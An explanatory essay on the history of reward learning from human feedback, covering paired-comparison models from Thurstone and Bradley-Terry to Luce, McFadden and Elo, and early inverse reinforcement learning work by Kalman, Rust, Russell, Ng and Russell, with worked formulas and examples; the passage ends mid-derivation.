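# How inverse reinforcement learning and the Bradley-Terry model led to reward learning from human feedback

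## What reward learning is, and how its ancestry has been told

Reward learning from human feedback is a way of training an AI system to do something nobody knows how to specify as a formula. People look at two of the system's outputs and pick the better one. Engineers collect many such choices, fit a function that gives preferred outputs higher scores, and then train the system to produce outputs that score well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI used it on ChatGPT, and Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA have used it on their own language models. It is now one of several stages of training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists it alongside instruction tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and a newer stage in which a program checks whether the model got a mathematical or coding problem right.

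The method has ideas in common with two older bodies of work. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a branch of machine learning, infers the reward that would explain observed behaviour. The statistics of paired comparisons estimates a score for each contestant from the results of contests, such as chess games or taste tests. Most reward models still use its best-known formula, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Bradley and Terry's influence on RLHF is easy to document. It is much less clear whether RLHF also descends from IRL or only resembles it, and the published histories differ on this.

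### The vocabulary, by way of a thermostat

Lambert uses the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step there is a situation (the current temperature) and an action (turning the heater on or off). The *policy* is the rule, possibly a random one, that picks the action in each situation, such as "on below 70, off otherwise". A *reward function* assigns a number to each situation or action. Here it assigns 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

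A *trajectory* is the ordered record of situations and actions in one run, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards along it. If the room's temperature over an evening is 65, 67, 69, 71, 73 and 71 degrees, the rewards are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, so the return is 3. Researchers often discount later rewards. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the return for the same evening is 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.59, or about 2.13. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with a high return by trial and error. The thermostat begins by switching the heater on and off more or less at random, and the learning algorithm gradually shifts it towards the actions that earned reward.

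In this story somebody wrote the reward function by hand. "One point within two degrees" is easy to write but probably wrong for a real household. People want a cool bedroom and a warm kitchen, they dislike a heater that clicks all night, and they care about the bill. They may be unable to say how they trade these things off, but still able to say which of two past evenings was more comfortable. An engineer can fit a function, called a *reward model*, to those judgments and use it in place of the hand-written one.

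The engineer could instead watch a resident work the heater by hand for a week and infer what the resident wanted. The week's record is a *demonstration*, and the inference from it is called inverse reinforcement learning. Both methods try to recover the household's hidden wishes, but they use different evidence. Most of the argument over RLHF's ancestry is about how much that difference matters.

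### The loop and its loss

For a language model, the policy is the model itself, the situation is a prompt such as a user's question, and the action is the whole answer. RLHF then runs in three steps.

The first step is to collect comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. In some interfaces, annotators instead rank half a dozen answers or score each from 1 to 5. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, note that developers often reduce these rankings and scores to chosen-and-rejected pairs, which discards information about how much better the chosen answer was.

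The second step is to fit the reward model. Usually this is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Write r(x, y) for the score it gives to answer y on prompt x. For each comparison, the standard loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the person's actual choice. The model calculates that probability by subtracting the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score and passing the difference through the logistic function σ, which gives a number between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 1, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31, but if it trails by 1, the loss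 is 1.31. At a lead of 4 the loss is only 0.02 and can hardly fall further, while at a deficit of 4 it is just over 4. Training therefore adjusts the model mostly in response to the pairs it currently gets wrong. Minimising the total loss over all pairs is ordinary maximum-likelihood estimation, which looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the result. The same loss also appears in the literature as log(1 + e^(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen))), which is algebraically identical but easy to write backwards. In 2023, Lambert and colleagues wrote it with the two scores swapped, and a model trained on that version would learn to prefer the rejected answers. The derivation in Lambert's textbook chapter *Reward Modeling* has the correct signs.

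In the third step, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, generally with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The penalty is used because the reward model only roughly approximates the judgments of the people who made the comparisons. According to Lambert and colleagues, reward models in the early language-model papers agreed with humans on roughly 60 to 75 per cent of pairs.

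Developers can run the three steps once, in sequence, or keep them all running together. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran them together, with people comparing new clips of behaviour while the policy was still learning. Later authors usually cite their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, as the start of RLHF.

### Where published histories begin

Lambert and colleagues trace the history furthest back. Their account begins with the advice in the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 to weigh a good or an evil together with its probability. It then covers Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures, Frank Ramsey's work on probability, and the utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which gives conditions under which a single number can represent a person's preferences. A parallel strand leads from control theory, where Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard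 worked out how to optimise a long sequence of decisions, to reinforcement learning. Deep learning comes last. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert summarises this history as a convergence of three areas: the study of preferences, optimal control with reinforcement learning, and deep learning systems.

IRL is nearly absent from that account, which itself notes that "there is little mention" of IRL in the RLHF literature, although the problem IRL studies is "highly related to learning a reward model". It attributes this to the engineering path that led to a stable version of RLHF. That explanation is plausible, but the account gives it only a sentence and does not trace the path.

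Lambert and colleagues wrote this history to find assumptions that RLHF took on with the tools it borrowed. Control theory, for example, assumes that a reward is fixed and well defined, so that an optimal policy exists, while human preferences drift and depend on how somebody asks the question. Finding such assumptions doesn't require showing that anyone who built RLHF had read Bentham. Their timeline uses different marks for the continuous development of a technology and for looser links of motivation and concept. The account is therefore a useful guide to what RLHF assumes, but weak evidence about where the method's builders got those assumptions.

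In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) give a much shorter history. They trace RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, in which comparisons between behaviours replace numerical rewards, and credit two groups with introducing it independently in 2011. They say the name RLHF came a decade later, in papers from 2021 and 2022, and at first meant the same thing. Christiano and colleagues used the older name.

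Kaufmann and colleagues discuss IRL mainly to explain why comparisons are better. Demonstrations do not robustly determine the reward. They require someone who can perform the task well, they make it hard for the learner to surpass that person, and people often act in ways they would not want a machine to copy. The survey excludes pure IRL because it covers only methods in which people give feedback interactively while the agent learns. IRL's small part in the survey therefore partly reflects the survey's scope, and is weaker evidence about the history than it might seem.

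Lambert's textbook starts between the utility theorists and 2011, with TAMER, a 2009 system in which a person scored an agent's actions as it went along. Lambert states that the history chapter follows the work that led to ChatGPT. Lambert's position on IRL is odd, as Lambert seems to recognise. In the chapter on reward models, Lambert calls their use "closely related to inverse reinforcement learning" and says that the two share a high-level problem, but differ so much in implementation and focus that people often treat them as separate areas. The book's lecture slides, *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, describe IRL as "conceptually close but oddly absent from RLHF practice".

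Sun and van der Schaar (2025) go furthest in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, where they hold that RLHF can be viewed as IRL. They say the same of direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, because both methods infer an underlying objective from human feedback. Yet their table of problem settings lists "Inverse-RL" and "Preference-based RL" in separate rows and puts RLHF and DPO in the latter.

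Some of this disagreement is about what "IRL" means. If it means inferring a reward from any evidence of what people want, then RLHF is IRL by definition. Their relationship is a historical question only if IRL means the narrower research programme that grew up around demonstrations. We can then ask what, if anything, the people who built RLHF took from that programme.

### What counts as a root

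A claim that one method descends from another can rest on an explicit acknowledgment of the earlier work, a person who carried an idea from one field to the other, or a shared formula. Histories of RLHF tend not to distinguish between these three kinds of evidence.

The most direct evidence of influence is an acknowledged debt. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as two earlier papers on learning from preferences, that their way of asking for comparisons closely follows a third, and that their loss follows the Bradley-Terry model. They present IRL as the method to use when demonstrations are available, and they allow that their work "could also be seen" as an instance of cooperative IRL, a 2016 framework in which a human and a robot jointly pursue the human's reward. "Follows" describes where a method came from, whereas "could be seen as"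 relates the finished work to other research. Neither phrase is conclusive, since authors sometimes cite work to satisfy reviewers and leave out ideas they picked up in conversation.

The influence of individual people is harder to trace. The same paper thanks Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot for reading drafts, and it cites a 2016 paper on "score-based inverse reinforcement learning" that both co-authored. They may have brought ideas from IRL into the paper, but most of a method is already written down by the time someone reads a draft, and the acknowledgment does not record what they contributed.

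A shared formula is poor evidence that one field descended from another. Rawat and Rust (2026) give an example in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Economists who study sequences of choices, such as when a firm replaces an engine, assume that the decision-maker sees things the observer cannot, so the choices look partly random from outside. In one strand of IRL, researchers instead give the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied. If the unseen factors follow the distribution economists usually assume, both approaches make the probability of an option proportional to the exponential of its value. Rawat and Rust, one of whom helped found the economic side, say the two fields arrived at this rule independently. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the two literatures as having "almost identical probabilistic structure but completely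 different vocabularies".

Economics and reinforcement learning probably developed separately because their aims differed. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, contrasts an "inference culture" in economics, where the goal is to understand the world, with a "control culture" in reinforcement learning, where the goal is to act in it. Researchers in the two fields could easily have worked on the same equation for years without reading each other's work.

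It is even easier to mistake a shared formula for influence in the case of RLHF, because the exponential rule contains the Bradley-Terry formula. For two options with values a and b, the rule gives the first a probability of e^a / (e^a + e^b). Dividing top and bottom by e^a gives σ(a − b), the expression inside the reward-model loss. Anyone who assumes exponential choice will therefore arrive at Bradley-Terry for pairs, even without knowing Bradley and Terry's work. So finding the formula in both an IRL paper and an RLHF paper does not show that either borrowed from the other.

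A theorem about a formula holds in every field that uses the formula, provided the other assumptions match. Economists and IRL researchers both found that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and that more data of the same kind can't distinguish between them. A reward model fitted to comparisons has a mild version of this problem, because adding ten points to every score doesn't change its predictions. It would have this problem even if IRL had never influenced RLHF.

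## 1927 to 1978: how comparisons were turned into scores

The freedom to add a constant to every score goes back to the first of these models, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone wanted to measure things that no instrument can measure, such as the quality of a child's handwriting or the strength of an opinion. He noted that a scale for such things has an arbitrary origin, so the researcher can assign zero to any one specimen. People's inconsistency gives evidence about the distances between specimens. If a judge compares the same two specimens many times, they are far apart on the scale if the judge picks the first 95 times in 100, and close together if it is 55 times in 100.

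### Thurstone's bell curve

In Thurstone's account, the strength of the impression a specimen makes on a judge varies from one look to the next. For each specimen, these strengths follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, around a typical value S. When comparing two specimens, the judge reports whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment. Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing that makes the impressions normal, rather than presenting the bell curve as a discovery about the mind. He also wrote that a rectangular distribution fits the data badly.

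His law for two specimens is

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Here x₁₂ is the observed proportion converted into standard deviations (80 per cent becomes 0.84), σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much each impression fluctuates, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. r can be positive, because a judge in a generous mood may overrate both specimens, or negative, because a fine specimen may make its neighbour look worse.

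Each pair of specimens supplies one equation. If every pair can have its own r, there are always more unknowns than equations, so Thurstone described five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. The simplest, Case V, gives all the fluctuations the same standard deviation σ and sets r to zero. The probability of preferring the first specimen is then Φ((S₁ − S₂) / (σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Thurstone recommended this case only for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a less simplified one to be more useful, but Case V is what most people now mean by Thurstone's model.

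Thurstone's method doesn't require comparisons to have a right answer, so it can be used on opinions, which don't have true strengths in the way that metal cylinders have true weights. His companion paper *Three Psychophysical Laws* points out that the proportions in the law are only proportions of similar judgments, with no outside standard of correctness. He later used the method on social values, and a retrospective piece, *The Measurement of Value*, mentions a scale for the relative seriousness of offences. Comparing two chatbot answers is much like comparing the seriousness of two crimes.

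Thurstone's law describes one person judging the same pair repeatedly, so the scale is that person's. To apply the law to a group in which each person judges once, Thurstone had to assume that the group's impressions also form a bell curve. He thought this was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements".

### Chess tournaments and roast pork

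The formula that reward models use came from a different problem. Chess tournaments usually rank players by their number of wins, which is fair if everyone plays everyone else equally often. It isn't fair if some players have faced stronger opponents. Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician better known for his work on set theory, addressed this in a paper of 1929, which appeared in English as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001). He gave each player a positive strength π, set the probability that player i beats player j at

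πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ),

and looked for the strengths that make the actual results most probable.

Almost nobody followed up on the paper. Glickman (2013), in *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)*, describes it as an isolated work, far ahead of its time, and says the field was mostly inactive for about 25 years afterward. According to David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, statisticians learned of the paper only in the mid-1960s, through the mathematicians John Moon and Leo Moser.

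By then Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had independently found the same formula, which is now named after them. They were working on food. Bradley wrote *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* (1953) at the Virginia Agricultural Experiment Station, under a contract with the federal Bureau of Agricultural Economics. An online textbook from Stanford describes their model as "introduced in 1952 for ranking chess players", but chess was Zermelo's application.

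Food researchers had good reasons to prefer comparisons to scores. Tasters use different parts of a numerical scale, and their palates tire quickly. Bradley quotes two food researchers who called such a scale a "rubber yardstick" because the gap between two samples' scores shrinks when a better third sample is added. Tasters don't need a consistent scale if they only have to say which of two samples is better.

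The 1952 paper used a taste test of roast pork as its example. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) recounts that two judges tasted meat from hogs raised on three diets, and each judge compared each pair of diets five times. The first judge gave the diets 1, 7 and 7 wins, and the second gave them 7, 5 and 3. With strengths scaled to add up to 1, the first diet gets 0.05 from the first judge and 0.53 from the second. Pooling the results gives strengths of 0.25, 0.43 and 0.33, and the test then finds almost no evidence of a difference between the diets. The diets did differ in taste, but the judges disagreed about which was better. Thurstone had warned about this kind of split, and Bradley and Terry had a test that could detect it in the first published use of their model.

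### Where the logistic curve comes from

Bradley later described the 1952 formula as a heuristic extension of the two-item case. Others have since given principled reasons for the formula, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than a dozen. One of the shortest, which the statistician I. J. Good gave in 1955, starts from betting odds.

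Suppose that odds multiply along a chain. If the odds are 4 to 1 that A beats B and 3 to 2 that B beats C, then the odds that A beats C are 4 × 1.5, or 6 to 1. Now pick any item R as a reference, and define the score of each item X as the logarithm of its odds against R:

s(X) = ln [ P(X beats R) / P(R beats X) ].

The odds of A against C equal the odds of A against R times the odds of R against C. The first factor is e^s(A), and the second is e^(−s(C)). Therefore

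P(A beats C) / P(C beats A) = e^(s(A) − s(C)).

Since the two probabilities add up to 1, solving for the first gives

P(A beats C) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(C)))).

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores, written σ in the reward-model loss. The score is the logarithm of Zermelo's strength, s = ln π. Bradley and Terry recommended working with the logarithms, which "occur on a linear scale and permit overall comparisons" (quoted in *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*).

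The choice of R doesn't affect the predictions, because a different reference item shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the differences between scores unchanged. In terms of strengths, multiplying every π by 10 adds 2.3 to every score, and the 10 cancels out of the formula. To pick one set of values, Bradley and Terry required the strengths to add up to 1, while Thurstone set one specimen to zero.

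Doubling all the scores, however, changes the predictions. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88 per cent chance. But the size of a unit depends on how much noise the model assumes. If the items were twice as far apart and the judge were twice as erratic, the judge would make the same choices just as often. Choices alone therefore can't distinguish strong preferences expressed erratically from weak ones expressed consistently.

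### Fitting the scores, and when there is a fit to find

With maximum-likelihood scores, each item's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number. Bradley illustrates the calculation with 372 judgments from a taste test of four versions of a product. The calculation starts with equal scores. Each round divides an item's wins by the sum of 1/(πᵢ + πⱼ) over all its comparisons, where πᵢ and πⱼ are the current scores of the two items compared, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. About ten rounds are usually enough. The final scores are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, which imply that version 3 should beat version 4 about 62 per cent of the time, even though nobody compared those two directly.

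Sometimes no finite scores fit the results best. Suppose A beats B ten times out of ten. The probability of that record under the model is 0.62 with a score gap of 3, 0.94 with a gap of 5, and 0.9995 with a gap of 10. It keeps rising as the gap grows, without ever reaching a maximum.

In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford stated the condition under which the maximum-likelihood scores are finite, and unique apart from an added constant. However the items are divided into two groups, at least one item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. If nobody has compared items across the two groups, a different constant can be added to each group's scores, so the data don't determine how one group ranks relative to the other. Zermelo had already dealt with the problem in his own way. According to Glickman's summary, the first half of Zermelo's paper splits a tournament into separate collections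 of players before maximising the likelihood.

Bradley thought the infinite gap came partly from the tasting itself. When one sample always wins, it gets a rating of 1 and all the others get 0, so "one good treatment obscures the differences among the others". He proposed dropping the winner and rating the rest against each other. In 1973 Roger Davidson and Daniel Solomon offered a Bayesian alternative, in which the experimenter adds imaginary comparison results to the real ones. If every item has some imaginary wins and losses against every other, Ford's condition always holds.

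### One example, two curves

An easier set of data shows how much the shape of the curve matters. Suppose A beats B in 8 of 10 trials, B beats C in 6 of 10, and nobody has compared A with C.

Under Bradley-Terry, the gap between A and B is the logarithm of the odds, ln(8/2) = ln 4 = 1.386. The gap between B and C is ln(6/4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405. The gap between A and C is their sum, ln 6 = 1.792, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 6/7, or 85.7 per cent.

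Thurstone's Case V follows the same steps with the normal curve. A proportion of 80 per cent corresponds to 0.842 standard deviations above the mean, and 60 per cent to 0.253. Their sum, 1.095, corresponds to 86.3 per cent.

It would take roughly 13,000 direct trials between A and C for the two predictions to differ by two standard errors. Ten trials per pair are far too few, since they leave the 80 per cent itself uncertain by about 13 percentage points. The two models also give similar results on real data. Bradley called the logistic density "very similar to the normal", thanking the statistician R. A. Fisher for a suggestion on the point. In 1982 he cited a comparison on typewriter carbon papers in which the two models gave very similar results. Hamilton and colleagues say that the fitted models are generally similar. People mostly chose the logistic curve because it was easier to work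 with.

The two curves do differ at the extremes. If A beats B 99 per cent of the time and B beats C 99 per cent of the time, C has about one chance in 9,800 of beating A under Bradley-Terry and about one in 600,000 under Thurstone's model. Both predictions are extrapolations far beyond the comparisons they are based on, and only an enormous experiment could show which is more accurate.

### From pairs to larger sets

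Psychologists and economists wanted to predict choices among more than two options. In 1957 the psychologist Roger Shepard was studying how people confuse similar stimuli. His subjects learned a separate response for each stimulus, and he wanted to predict how often they would give the response for a different one. In his model, the probability falls exponentially with the psychological distance between the two stimuli, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. The models for pork and chess use the same steps of exponentiating and then dividing by the total. Christiano and colleagues cite Shepard and Luce together for this rule.

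R. Duncan Luce, also a psychologist, started from a principle. His choice axiom of 1959 concerns how the probabilities change when some options disappear from the menu. If P(i) is the probability of choosing option i from the full menu, the probability of choosing it from a smaller menu S is P(i) divided by the total probability of everything in S. Taking options away doesn't change the relative odds of those that remain. Setting each option's strength π equal to its probability on the full menu gives

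P(i from S) = πᵢ / (sum of πⱼ over all j in S).

For a menu of two, this is Bradley-Terry.

The economist Daniel McFadden derived the formula in the 1970s by treating a choice as maximising a value that the researcher can only partly observe. A commuter, for example, picks the option i with the highest value Uᵢ = sᵢ + εᵢ, where sᵢ is the part the researcher can calculate and εᵢ is everything else. McFadden assumed that the ε terms are independent and follow the extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution, in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)).

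To find the probability of picking A, first hold U_A at some value x. All the other options fall below x with probability exp(−e^(−x) × the sum of their e^sⱼ). Multiply this by the probability density of U_A at x, then add up over all values of x. Writing t for e^(−x), the calculation becomes

P(A) = ∫₀^∞ e^s(A) exp(−t Σⱼ e^sⱼ) dt = e^s(A) / Σⱼ e^sⱼ,

where the sum now includes A. This is the logit model, and it is Luce's formula with π = e^s. With normal noise in place of extreme-value noise, the same reasoning leads back to Thurstone, whose version has the name probit. Statisticians had published the link between extreme-value noise and Bradley-Terry in the 1960s, as Hamilton and colleagues record.

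McFadden's other, more consequential change was to calculate an option's score from its attributes, such as its cost and travel time, and to estimate how much each attribute counts. Bradley and Terry gave each item its own number, so an item that nobody had compared had no score. McFadden's fitted model could score an option that didn't exist yet. Koyejo's lecture slides, *Human Preference Models*, give the best-known example, McFadden's forecast of demand for the Bay Area's BART railway before it was running. A reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared. It calculates the score from the text, using a neural network instead of a short list of attributes.

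Robin Plackett extended the formula to complete rankings in 1975, with horse races in mind. One picks the winner from the whole field by Luce's rule, then the second-placed horse from those left, and so on. In the earlier example the strengths of A, B and C are in the ratio 6 : 1.5 : 1, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 6/8.5 × 1.5/2.5, or 42.4 per cent. Bradley and Terry had already proposed a formula for ranking three items in 1952, and Bradley notes that it is consistent with Luce's axiom.

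The Plackett-Luce model, as it came to be known, assumes people rank from the top down. If they instead pick the worst item first, using the same pairwise odds, the same ranking has a probability of 43.6 per cent. The difference is small here, but it means that modelling a ranking requires an assumption about how somebody made it, which modelling a single comparison between two items does not.

### Elo's running total

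Chess federations had a practical problem that none of these methods solved. Players join and leave, their strength changes, and new results arrive every week, so nobody wanted to refit every score by hand. Arpad Elo, a physics teacher who chaired the United States Chess Federation's rating committee from 1959 to 1976, devised a rule that changes only the ratings of the two people who have just played. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, set out the system in full. After each game,

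new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result),

where a win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a draw as one half.

In the logistic version, the expected result is 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)). This is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, so the gap of ln 6 between A and C becomes 311 points. With K set at 32, A takes 4.6 points from C if A wins, as expected, and loses 27.4 points to C if C wins.

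Lecture slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* point out that this update is stochastic gradient ascent on the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Each new result moves the scores a small step in the direction that makes that result more probable, and K is the step size. With a large K, ratings follow changes in form quickly but fluctuate more. Engineers train reward models by the same kind of small steps. This interpretation of Elo's system came later. His own tables used the normal curve, which puts the original system closer to Thurstone's model than to Bradley and Terry's.

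### What the critics had already noticed

Luce's axiom implies that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The economist Gérard Debreu gave a counterexample in his 1960 review of Luce's book. A customer chooses a recording of Debussy's quartet over either of two recordings of Beethoven's eighth symphony with probability 3/5, and has no preference between the two Beethoven recordings, which differ only in their conductor. Luce's formula gives the three records strengths of 3, 2 and 2, so the probability of choosing Debussy falls from 3/5 to 3/7 when all three are available. The formula therefore predicts that a customer who favoured Debussy will probably choose Beethoven once a second recording of the same symphony is added. Transport economists use a similar example with a car, a red bus and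 a blue bus.

Luce had partly anticipated this objection. As Hamilton and colleagues explain, he accepted that complex choices go through stages, such as picking a composer and then a recording, and that the stages affect the result, but he defended the axiom for simple decisions. Another reply is to let the noise be correlated. The two Beethoven recordings share most of what makes them attractive on a given day, so their fluctuations should be correlated. Koyejo gives correlated normal noise as the standard fix, which restores the correlation term r that Thurstone had in his full law and dropped from Case V.

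Bradley-Terry fits every pair in Debreu's example perfectly, but similarity causes trouble for pairs too, as in an example credited to the statistician Leonard Savage. A boy cannot decide between a pony and a bicycle. He prefers a bicycle with a bell to the same bicycle without one, say 99 per cent of the time. Bradley-Terry must then predict that he will choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony 99 per cent of the time. In the model, his near-certainty about the bell implies a huge difference in value, when it really comes from the two bicycles being so easy to compare. Thurstone's full law can handle this case, because a high r lets a small difference produce a nearly unanimous choice, but Case V fails in the same way as Bradley-Terry. This is the early objection most damaging to learning a reward from pairs, because it concerns the size of the gaps in value, which the method is supposed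 to measure.

Amos Tversky challenged the idea that each option has a single score. In a 1969 experiment, he asked people to choose between pairs drawn from five gambles. The first offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00, and each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, ending with an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The chances in neighbouring gambles looked almost equal, so many subjects took the larger prize. The difference in chances between the first and last gambles was obvious, so they took the better odds. Their preferences therefore formed a cycle, which no assignment of scores can represent, whichever curve turns the scores into probabilities.

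Tversky had built the gambles to produce this effect, and he ran the main experiment on eight people chosen from eighteen because they had shown signs of it. When Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985, the violations were statistically significant for only one of the eight. The experiment shows that circular preferences can happen but gives little idea of how common they are.

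An occasional circle is not evidence against the model. In the example with A, B and C, Bradley-Terry gives a 6.9 per cent chance that a single round of comparisons produces "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A", and the same chance of the opposite circle. Circles that keep running in one direction are evidence against it. Bradley also had a general check, which compares the model's predictions with those of a looser model that gives every pair its own probability. In the taste test with four versions, the mismatch was no larger than chance would produce. He reported that the model usually fitted food and consumer data well, and that when it didn't, one of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

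Ties were a more common problem. Thurstone did not allow "equal" judgments, but tasters often cannot tell two samples apart. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper's 1967 model treats a tie as a difference too small to notice and adds a threshold parameter θ. The probability that i wins becomes πᵢ / (πᵢ + θπⱼ), and the remaining probability goes to ties. In 1970 Davidson instead gave the tie its own strength, ν√(πᵢπⱼ), alongside πᵢ and πⱼ. With θ = 2 and ν = 1, both models predict that equal items tie a third of the time. When one item is four times as strong as the other, its odds of winning, excluding ties, remain 4 to 1 under Davidson's model but rise to 6 to 1 under Rao and Kupper's. Bradley found that the two models gave very similar results in practice and left the choice to personal preference. Discarding ties gives the most powerful test of whether two products differ, but estimating market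 shares requires keeping them.

The order of tasting can also matter. Experimenters usually present each pair equally often in both orders, but this doesn't fully cancel the effect. If being first doubles a sample's strength and the true odds of A against B are 4 to 1, A wins 88.9 per cent of the time when it comes first and 66.7 per cent when it comes second. The average is 77.8 per cent, instead of the 80 per cent implied by the true odds. The remedy was again an extra parameter, estimated along with the scores.

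## 1964 to 2006: inferring a reward from expert behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a record of what somebody did, assuming that they were good at getting what they wanted. This is less information than Bradley and Terry had, because their tasters said which sample they preferred. Control engineers posed a version of the problem in the 1960s, and economists posed another in the 1980s. Computer scientists gave it its present name in 1998.

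### Autopilots and bus engines

To design an autopilot, a control engineer would write a performance index, which adds up the costs of error and effort over time, and then calculate the control law (in the language of reinforcement learning, the policy) with the lowest total. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the inverse problem of finding every performance index that would make a given control law optimal. He solved it for linear systems with quadratic costs and a single control variable. In that setting, a stable control law is optimal for some index exactly when its feedback reduces the effect of component variations at every frequency.

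Kalman was interested in what optimal control laws have in common. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, used his idea to ask what human operators were trying to achieve. They took published models of how people steer to cancel an error on a display. In the simplest case, the error x shrinks by itself at a rate a, and the operator pushes against it with a force Kx. If effort costs the square of the force, this behaviour is optimal when squared error has the weight

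Q = K(K + 2a).

With K = 3 and a = 1, the operator behaves as if squared error mattered 15 times as much as squared effort.

Only the ratio of the weights matters, since doubling both leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Larger systems had more unknown weights than equations, so Obermayer and Muckler had to assume that many of the weights were zero. Even then, some weights came out negative, as if the operator wanted a bigger error, and the results showed little consistency. There was generally only one subject per condition. Obermayer and Muckler suggested that people might be minimising something other than squared error, or reacting to information that the models left out.

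They also warned that any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal for some choice of costs. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) proved that every linear system whose feedback depends only on the current state is optimal for some quadratic index, if the index may include products of state and control. So we learn very little about an operator by showing that the operator is optimal for some index. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, worked out the general conditions under which two criteria lead to the same control law.

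In 1987 the economist John Rust studied how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month which buses needed a replacement engine. Rust assumed that Zurcher was minimising long-run costs by weighing the price of an engine against maintenance costs that rise with mileage, and that he also considered factors Rust couldn't see. To estimate the costs, Rust started with a guess, solved for the replacement policy that would be best under it, and calculated how probable Zurcher's actual decisions were under that policy. He then adjusted the guess and repeated the process until the decisions were as probable as possible.

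Economists call this structural estimation, because it estimates the costs behind the decisions as well as their pattern. Knowing the costs lets an economist predict what Zurcher would do if engines became more expensive, even if the price never changed in the data. The prediction depends on assumptions that can barely be tested with the data. For instance, Rust had to assume a rate at which Zurcher discounted the future, because very different rates fitted the data almost equally well.

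*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits Kalman with the first formulation of the IRL problem, and a footnote in a 2004 paper by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng mentions related examples in biomechanics and economics.

### Russell's question

The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). The task is to find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given a record of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, its sensory inputs if they matter, and a model of the environment if there is one.

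Russell had a scientific reason and an engineering reason for inferring rewards from behaviour. A foraging bee trades off nectar against flight time and the risk from wind and predators. A biologist who specifies those trade-offs in advance has assumed what needs explaining, so the reward should be estimated from data. Engineers often have only a rough idea of which reward would produce the behaviour they want.

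### Every reward that fits

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins with the easiest case, in which there are finitely many situations, or states, and the reward depends only on the state. The observer knows the expert's whole policy and the probability that each action leads from one state to another.

Write a₁ for whatever the expert does in each state, and a for any alternative. Let P_a₁ and P_a be the tables of transition probabilities under the two, and let R be the list of unknown rewards, one for each state. The value V of a state is the discounted return that the expert collects from there onwards. It equals the reward in that state plus γ times the average value of the next state, where γ is the discount factor, so V = R + γP_a₁V. Solving for V gives

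V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The expert's policy is optimal if switching to another action never leads to better states on average. The reward in the current state is the same whichever action the expert takes, so it cancels, leaving the condition P_a₁V ≥ P_aV in every state. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's inequality:

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every alternative a.

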